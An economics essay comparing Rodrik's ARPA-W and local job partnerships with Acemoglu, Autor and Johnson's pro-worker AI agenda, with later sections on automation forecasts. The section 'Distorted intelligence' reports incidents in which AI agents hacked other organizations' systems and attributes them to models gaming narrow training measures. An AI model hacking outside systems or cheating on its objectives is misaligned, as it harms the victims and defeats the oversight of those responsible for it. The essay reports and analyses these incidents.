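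Walking away from a failing project is hard. Solyndra's business depended on a high price for silicon, and that price was collapsing before the government approved its loan guarantee. Yet President Obama visited the company and praised it, and its main private investor was one of his important fundraisers. Rodrik blames poor monitoring and a political stake in the company's success. Quarterly ratings would improve monitoring, but an agency that promises jobs may find it even harder to drop a project.

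Revision also works only for effects that officials can observe in time. Within a year they could learn whether nurses use a new tool and what it lets them do. The effects on suppliers, competitors and later inventions may take a decade to appear, so officials would not see them in quarterly reviews. On this point the Economic Innovation Group has the stronger argument.

Its warnings apply more to regulation than to a research agency, though. It recalls the automatic telephone switch, which put many operators out of work and left them in worse jobs or none. Later groups of young women found work elsewhere, and the switches led to modern telecommunications. It concludes that governments should help displaced workers and leave the technology alone. ARPA-W could not have banned the switch. It could have wasted public money on a worse alternative, but the telephone company could still have installed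 the switch.

### Local partnerships in place of a fixed subsidy

The other half of Rodrik's plan deals with firms, because new technology will not create good jobs if employers have no use for it. He expects most of these jobs to be in services. Manufacturing now provides less than a tenth of US jobs, and he doubts that even a successful industrial policy would bring manufacturing jobs back. In South Korea, manufacturing grew from 20 to 29 percent of output between 1990 and 2018, while its share of employment fell from 26 to 17 percent.

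Under the plan, local coalitions of officials, businesses, workers and community groups would compete for federal money. The winners would set a target, such as a number of good jobs by a certain date, and appoint a full-time official to run the program. Firms could get help suited to their needs, for example training for a particular skill, better infrastructure or advice on technology. In return, they would make "soft" commitments about how many good jobs they would create. A firm that planned to move work abroad might agree to wait a few years, in case higher productivity made the move unnecessary.

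A firm would lose its support for failing to report, for fraud, or for repeatedly falling short of what similar firms had achieved, but not merely for missing a target. Rodrik wants honest information from employers, and they are less likely to provide it if every missed goal brings a penalty.

Rodrik and Sabel had already rejected the simpler policy of paying employers a fixed amount for each good job, because governments know too little to set the amount. Rodrik now adds an argument that Martin Weitzman made about pollution in 1974. Suppose a town needs 500 good jobs to recover from a factory closure. A subsidy of 5,000 dollars per job limits the cost of each one, but firms may create only 200. A target of 500 delivers the jobs, though some may be very expensive. If falling short would do more harm than overpaying, the target is better. But Weitzman assumes that firms have to meet the target,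 and Rodrik's commitments are soft, so the argument weakens the case for the subsidy more than it strengthens the case for his alternative.

Rodrik's more practical argument is that firms need different things. One may lack trained workers and another a decent road, and the same payment would solve neither problem well. He cites Timothy Bartik, an economist of local development, who finds that customized services can create jobs at a much lower cost than tax incentives. State and local governments nevertheless spend far more on business tax incentives, at over 46 billion dollars a year, than on customized training and business advice, at about 1 billion. The average large incentive package costs 160 million dollars for 1,500 promised jobs, or about 107,000 dollars per job.

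The wider evidence is indirect, but it supports Rodrik's case for monitoring more than his case against subsidies. Enterprise zones, which give tax breaks to every firm in an area, have a poor record. Programs that screen applicants and make payment depend on results have done better, and subsidies in Britain and Italy raised employment most at smaller firms. But these programs still paid subsidies, and the studies mostly measured the number of jobs rather than their quality.

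### The example of long-term care

Rodrik's test case is the care of elderly and disabled people, especially at home. Demand is growing as the population ages, yet agencies struggle to find workers because the pay and conditions are bad. Many aides aren't allowed to change a bandage or give eye drops, so they have little chance to become more productive and earn more.

Rodrik follows Paul Osterman, a management scholar who has studied the industry, and describes three ways to improve these jobs. The government could require higher wages, or Medicare and Medicaid could pay more for care in the hope that employers pass the money on. Rodrik thinks both might help, but he puts more trust in the third approach, raising productivity. Aides would get better training, more responsibility, and digital tools for recording a patient's condition and responding quickly. They might then prevent some hospital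 stays and help patients manage chronic illness. Better pay would support the change, since workers who feel respected are more willing to take on new duties.

The example also shows why ARPA-W would not be enough on its own. A tool that helps an aide treat a wound is useless if the rules forbid the aide to touch the bandage. When better care keeps a patient out of the hospital, much of the saving goes to Medicare or another insurer, and the agency that employs the aide may get nothing. Unless insurers share the saving, aides could become more productive without earning more.

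Parts of the local plan existed before Rodrik published it. The American Rescue Plan of 2021 set aside $1 billion for regional partnerships and $500 million for a Good Jobs Challenge, which funded training linked to employers. Rodrik called these programs the closest in spirit to his plan but thought them too small. Congress had also shown some interest in new research agencies, and ARPA-H, for health, opened in March 2022. No federal innovation program made labor-friendly technology a priority at the time, and ARPA-W was only a proposal.

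### Would it be easier to redistribute?

In *Redesigning AI*, part of a 2021 Boston Review forum on AI, Acemoglu argued for changing the direction of research. Daniel Susskind, an economist who writes about the future of work, replied that Acemoglu had dismissed redistribution too quickly. Acemoglu had called it a fantasy to build shared prosperity mostly on redistribution, but that would be necessary only if most people had no work, which he did not expect. Susskind asked about a more likely case, in which 15 or 20 percent of people cannot find a job.

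He also used Acemoglu's comparison with climate change against him. Governments try to limit global warming and also prepare for it. Acemoglu offered a plan to limit automation but none for adapting to it, even though he admitted that changing course would be difficult.

Acemoglu's main answer is still that work gives people purpose as well as income. Susskind doubts this, noting that 53 percent of workers in the United States say they are not engaged in their work and another 13 percent are actively disengaged, while about 15 million people in Britain volunteer. If work turns out to be essential to a meaningful life, he adds, the government could guarantee everyone a job. Many public employees, such as nurses and social workers, already do work that is hard to automate.

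Rodrik still argues that income support does not fix the shortage of good jobs, and he points to the damage in communities that lost their employers. But those communities lost wages and work at the same time, so we can't tell from their experience how they would have fared if the government had fully replaced the wages. Rodrik also says his program needs a strong safety net beside it, so he does not ask anyone to choose between the two. The safety net would address much of Susskind's worry about what happens if efforts to steer technology fail.

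## Their prescriptions for AI, 2023 to 2026

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and his MIT colleague Simon Johnson studied a thousand years of technology and found that better machines often did little for ordinary workers. Wages rose when technology also created new work and workers had enough power to claim part of the gains. Britain's handloom weavers had neither, and their earnings fell by about two thirds in the early nineteenth century. Acemoglu and Johnson feared the same would happen with AI.

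Three years later, Acemoglu and Johnson joined David Autor to describe an alternative in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026). They define pro-worker AI as AI that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do, a definition that many useful technologies don't meet.

### Five kinds of technology

Expertise earns a high wage only if somebody needs it and few people have it. American school crossing guards earn about $40,000 a year and air traffic controllers about $145,000, though both prevent collisions. Almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days, while a controller needs years of training. A technology can therefore make workers more productive and still lower their pay if it lets many other people do the same job.

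Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five kinds:

- Labor-augmenting technology makes workers better at what they already do. An electrician with an electric cable stripper finishes sooner, but if the price of wiring falls faster than the amount of wiring grows, electricians earn less.
- Capital-augmenting technology improves an existing machine, for example with a lighter and faster cable stripper. Its effect on wages is uncertain for the same reason.
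- Automation, such as a robot that installs cable, raises productivity but makes the electrician's expertise less valuable and lowers labor's share of income.
- Expertise-leveling technology lets people with less training do an expert's work. With a pulse oximeter, a medical technician can measure blood oxygen without a blood test. The technician gains, and the people who used to run the test may lose.
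- New task-creating technology requires expertise that nobody needed before. Ethernet and fiber-optic networks gave electricians complicated systems to plan, install and maintain.

The three economists call only the last kind unambiguously pro-worker, because it increases demand for human expertise without making existing expertise less scarce. They cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 worked in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

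But new work does not always go to the people who lost the old work. Between 1940 and 1980, new skilled factory and office jobs appeared while machines took over other factory and office tasks. After 1980, automation mostly removed production and clerical jobs, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required a degree. Some new work also pays badly. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly warehouse and delivery jobs that people can learn quickly. "Unambiguously" therefore seems too strong, unless it refers to workers as a whole and to tasks that are hard to learn.

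### Three tools for aircraft mechanics

The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics and avionics technicians in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for these workers.

The Aviation Maintenance Automator uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide someone with no special training through a repair. Airlines would save money and mechanics' pay would fall, although the job would open up to people who now earn less elsewhere.

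The AMT Assistant is for trained mechanics. They upload photographs, data and notes, and it suggests tests and repairs and completes the paperwork. With it, mechanics could deal with rarer faults, and beginners would learn faster and then compete with veterans for difficult work.

AMT Liftoff helps aircraft mechanics learn to maintain spacecraft, first in simulations and later on the job. The three economists consider it unequivocally pro-worker because almost nobody does this work yet, so the newly trained mechanics would undercut almost no one. They admit that such cases are rare. Within a few years, the first spacecraft technicians would face new competitors too.

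The real products they describe are mostly closer to the Assistant. Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment, has a tool that reportedly halves the time engineers take to write a maintenance report, but there are no data on its wage effects. The best evidence comes from a Chinese delivery platform, which added a chatbot that converts speech to text and back so that drivers with hearing impairments could phone customers. These drivers came to match other drivers in customer reviews and exceed them in performance. The tool helped them, but it created no new task, and other drivers may have lost some orders.

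If tools like Liftoff are rare, a pro-worker policy will mostly support tools that help some workers at the expense of others. Someone has to decide whose gains matter more, and the three economists' definition does not settle this.

### Market failures and nine policies

Employers should want tools that make their workers more productive. Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons why the market may still neglect them.

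Some firms automate to weaken a union, and others to recover rents, the part of a wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere. Replacing workers who earn rents can raise profits even if it lowers productivity, and Acemoglu and Restrepo have found that firms tend to automate tasks with high rents. AI companies already know how to build and sell automation software, and start-ups make what large companies will buy. Many AI researchers also see artificial general intelligence (AGI), machines that exceed all human capabilities, as their field's highest goal.

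These are plausible reasons to expect too much automation, but the three economists acknowledge that there are no authoritative estimates of how much AI spending goes toward automation. They rely on anecdotes instead.

They suggest nine directions for policy and start with health care and education, where the government already pays many of the bills. Public insurance covered 43 percent of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spent on health care in 2023. Medicare could, for instance, change what it pays for treatment by nurse practitioners who use AI. A 2009 law set a precedent by rewarding hospitals that adopted electronic records and penalizing those that did not. The share of hospitals with such records rose from about 10 percent to nearly 100 percent in less than a decade. That is good evidence that public money can spread a technology quickly, although it is harder to spread one that improves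 people's jobs.

The government would also need its own AI experts. It could fund research on how people and AI can work together, because some combinations perform worse than either alone. Acemoglu and colleagues would award some of the money through competitive prizes. They would tax labor and machines equally, enforce antitrust law against dominant AI companies, and give workers a voice in how employers use AI. They would also create property rights to protect people whose work trains an AI system that may replace them, and loosen occupational licensing so that a nurse with better tools could do more of the work now reserved for doctors.

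In a July essay, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right* (2026), Acemoglu also proposed a tax on digital advertising, subsidized demonstration projects and a market in which experts could sell high-quality data. Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers' Interests Is Heresy* (2026) defends him against an attack in The Economist but calls his proposals "all too vague". That criticism is fair for most of the nine directions, which come without budgets or draft rules. Rodrik's plan for ARPA-W explained in much more detail how an agency would manage its projects.

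### Rodrik on consumers and producers

Rodrik cited the pro-worker paper within weeks. In *Consumers or Workers First?* (2026), he complains that economists judge an economy by how much it lets people consume. He sees the same habit in the Democratic Party's focus on affordability and in the "abundance" movement, which wants to build more housing and clean energy. People also get community, dignity and identity from their jobs, and losing a job reduces their well-being several times as much as the lost income would explain.

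A government that sees a shortage of workers in long-term care will look for cheaper care, while one that sees a shortage of good jobs will try to improve the work, which should also attract more people to it. According to the version of the column in Social Europe's *Beyond Affordability* (2026), small teams that organize their own work can provide better jobs and also save money through lower turnover and fewer hospital stays. Drawing on Acemoglu and colleagues, Rodrik says companies may prefer technology that tightens their control over workers, even though AI could give workers more responsibility.

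The pro-worker paper does not cite Rodrik in return, even though the Hamilton Project published both the paper and his ARPA-W proposal. The two programs still overlap a good deal.

| | Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson | Rodrik |
|---|---|---|
| Public research | Grants, and prizes on the DARPA model | ARPA-W, whose managers set and revise milestones |
| Where to start | Health care and education | Long-term care and other services |
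| Worker voice | Unions and other groups help shape the use of AI | Workers have a say in firms and local coalitions |
| Dealing with firms | Antitrust action against dominant AI companies | Help for local and smaller firms that commit to good jobs |
| Rules | Looser licensing, with limits on surveillance and untested AI | Some rules that improve work at a cost in efficiency |

The two programs borrow different things from DARPA. A prize rewards whoever reaches a goal and leaves the method to the competitors, while ARPA-W would supervise each project as it develops. Prizes suit goals that officials can state in advance, such as a tool that helps nurses detect an illness earlier. Rodrik's method seems more useful when nobody yet knows what a better job for a home care aide would look like.

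Acemoglu and his coauthors put much more emphasis than Rodrik on equal taxation, antitrust and property rights in expertise. Those policies would change the incentives of the companies that develop AI. Rodrik concentrates on the employers that use it, and on bargains that differ from place to place. In his 2025 book *Shared Prosperity in a Fractured World*, he treats climate change, the decline of the middle class and global poverty as problems to solve together, and again looks to services for most good jobs.

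Rodrik's position on regulation is compatible with that of Acemoglu and colleagues because they are concerned with different kinds of rules. Rodrik points out that safety rules, which limit how people work, have slowed construction in the United States but have also greatly reduced deaths and injuries. He would accept some loss of efficiency for safer and less precarious work. Acemoglu and colleagues want fewer licensing restrictions, which limit who may do the work, because these raise prices and protect incumbents. Rodrik's example of aides who may not change a bandage also supports looser limits on who does what, and Acemoglu and colleagues would update health and safety rules to restrain intrusive monitoring.

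Rodrik has the more complete strategy for developing countries. Social Europe's page of his columns, *Dani Rodrik*, summarizes his view that growth through industrialization is faltering, and that poor countries should try to raise productivity in the services that employ most of their people. Acemoglu and colleagues are instead helping to develop a tool, an AI aid that shows teachers which students are struggling and with what. They plan to test it in a large Indian state and later in Kenya and Nigeria. Such a tool would fit Rodrik's strategy well, but schools would need to be able to afford it and teachers would need time to use it.

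### Distorted intelligence and the limits on AI

In the autumn of 2026 Acemoglu turned to safety. *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (Acemoglu 2026) responds to incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other organizations' systems. He suspects this happened because developers train models to score well on narrow measures that cannot capture everything people want, and the models learn to do so in ways nobody authorized. He calls the result distorted intelligence, a "brittle house of cards" that will fail more often as people demand more of it, and doubts that it is leading to superintelligence.

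The economist Joshua Gans answered Acemoglu on Twitter, and the two agreed to publish the discussion. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Gans (2026) replies that an AI system can be both superintelligent and distorted, as AI safety researchers have long feared. He is right, because a system that cheats on its tests may still be very capable, and its distorted goals would then do more damage.

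Gans describes Acemoglu's remedy as confining AI to safe uses and handling it more like an engineered pathogen than an everyday tool. He objects that such limits would have prevented most of today's uses and would leave experiments to a few organizations. He would rather deal with problems as they appear, as societies do with people. That works for mistakes that somebody can notice and repair, but it is a poor plan for an attack on a hospital or a power grid, so the case for limits depends a lot on the use.

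Acemoglu also argues that if AI will transform society, democratic institutions should choose its direction. He rejects the view that political polarization or the complexity of AI justifies leaving the choice to experts, and he doubts that competition and well-meaning executives are enough to protect the public. In *World must carefully consider AI’s purpose*, an essay on the Pope's intervention in the debate, he calls for rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons, as well as antitrust action and rights over data. His program would still need experts, since the February paper proposes a new group of AI specialists inside the federal government. Voters could set the goals and leave the details to these specialists.

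Rodrik wants governments to regulate AI. He worries about what happens to people who let AI think for them, and does not seem to have taken a position on rogue agents or superintelligence. *To Work for Us, AI Must Not Think for Us* (Rodrik 2026) uses a model by Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar. In the model, people who work through a problem also add to the general knowledge that others draw on. If AI gives everyone good advice about their particular problems, they have less reason to learn, and general knowledge shrinks. In the worst case it disappears, along with the material that AI learns from. Rodrik calls this only a theoretical possibility for now and notes that other assumptions lead to better outcomes, but he considers the danger real.

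In that April column, Rodrik still saw choosing and framing research questions as his own job. By November he was less sure. He asked a chatbot to advise a president on a crisis in home care, and it wrote a detailed memo with a budget and, unprompted, a political strategy. When he asked for bolder ideas, it suggested drafting young people into a corps to look after the old. In *The Five Stages of AI Grief*, Rodrik (2026) concludes that society must restrain the use of AI, which he compares to performance-enhancing drugs.

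He also compares the user of AI to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast to resist the Sirens. Sinha (2026), in *Modern-day Ulysses on AI sea*, observes that other people tied the ropes, help that a student with a midnight deadline doesn't have. Sinha would have professional regulators require some unaided work, just as pilots must keep landing planes by hand. This is more practical than relying on self-restraint, although it protects skills better than it protects jobs.

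### Can anyone define "pro-worker"?

Gans had criticized the pro-worker paper earlier in the year. He doubts that anyone can define "pro-worker" clearly enough to guide policy. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) endorses his criticism and argues that technology's effects on jobs are unpredictable and depend on millions of business decisions.

Two tools discussed in the pro-worker paper illustrate the problem. Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant for low-paid workers, guides cleaners through their tasks and uses computer vision to check the results. Amazon manages its delivery drivers through its Flex app, which monitors them and can dismiss them. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two are technologically similar and differ in what their designers intended. They don't know which approach will win, or whether employers will eventually use Empowerment Companion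 for surveillance.

An agency that funds a tool therefore cannot be sure what it is paying for. It could attach conditions to the tool's use, such as a ban on automated dismissal, and check what happens to pay and responsibility after a trial. Rodrik treats definitions as provisional, which helps here. But the conditions would bind only employers who accept the money, and others could still use the same technology as they liked.

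### If AI can do expert work sooner

Acemoglu and colleagues call AGI a distant goal and think AI will usually work better as a partner than as a replacement. Their main reason is that a tool that replaces an expert must be almost flawless, whereas a tool that advises one can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. In his July essay, Acemoglu predicts that AI will be able to replace people completely in less than 5 percent of work over the next ten years. He recalls that dictation software reached 95 percent accuracy in 1997, yet consumers got little from it for the next two decades.

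AI has improved much faster than that comparison suggests. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded 2.5 percent of the time. About a year later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported a score of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, more than sixteen times as high.

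At that 41 percent success rate, AI would reach Acemoglu's 5 percent if similar projects made up only an eighth of all work. But many jobs consist of other tasks, such as physical care or dealing with colleagues, and freelance projects come with clearer instructions than most office work. A client also has to check which results are good, and that may take an expert. The need for checking supports the idea of AI as a partner for now, but it is a weak basis for a ten-year forecast, because a higher success rate would leave less to check.

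The job figures have changed more slowly. In November, Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US had found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend predicted. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from people firms never hired, and AI is only one possible cause. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37 percent of companies saw any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Acemoglu seems to be right that firms take time to adopt a technology, but he has probably underestimated how soon AI will be able to do the work.

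In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz model a government that can influence technology and also redistribute income. Steering is more valuable when redistribution is costly or inefficient. As machines start to reduce the value of labor, the case for steering at first gets stronger. Past a certain point it weakens, and the government should rely more on redistribution because steering may stop being worthwhile.

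Suppose, for example, that steering costs an economy one dollar in every hundred and raises wages by 5 percent. If workers earn 60 of the hundred dollars, they gain three. If machines have reduced workers' earnings to 10 dollars, workers gain only 50 cents, and the government would do better to tax the machines' owners and give workers the money.

Labor received about 52 percent of US national income in 2016, according to Acemoglu and colleagues, so the country was probably far from that point. A single benchmark cannot show how quickly the country is approaching it, because the result depends on what people earn as well as what AI can do.
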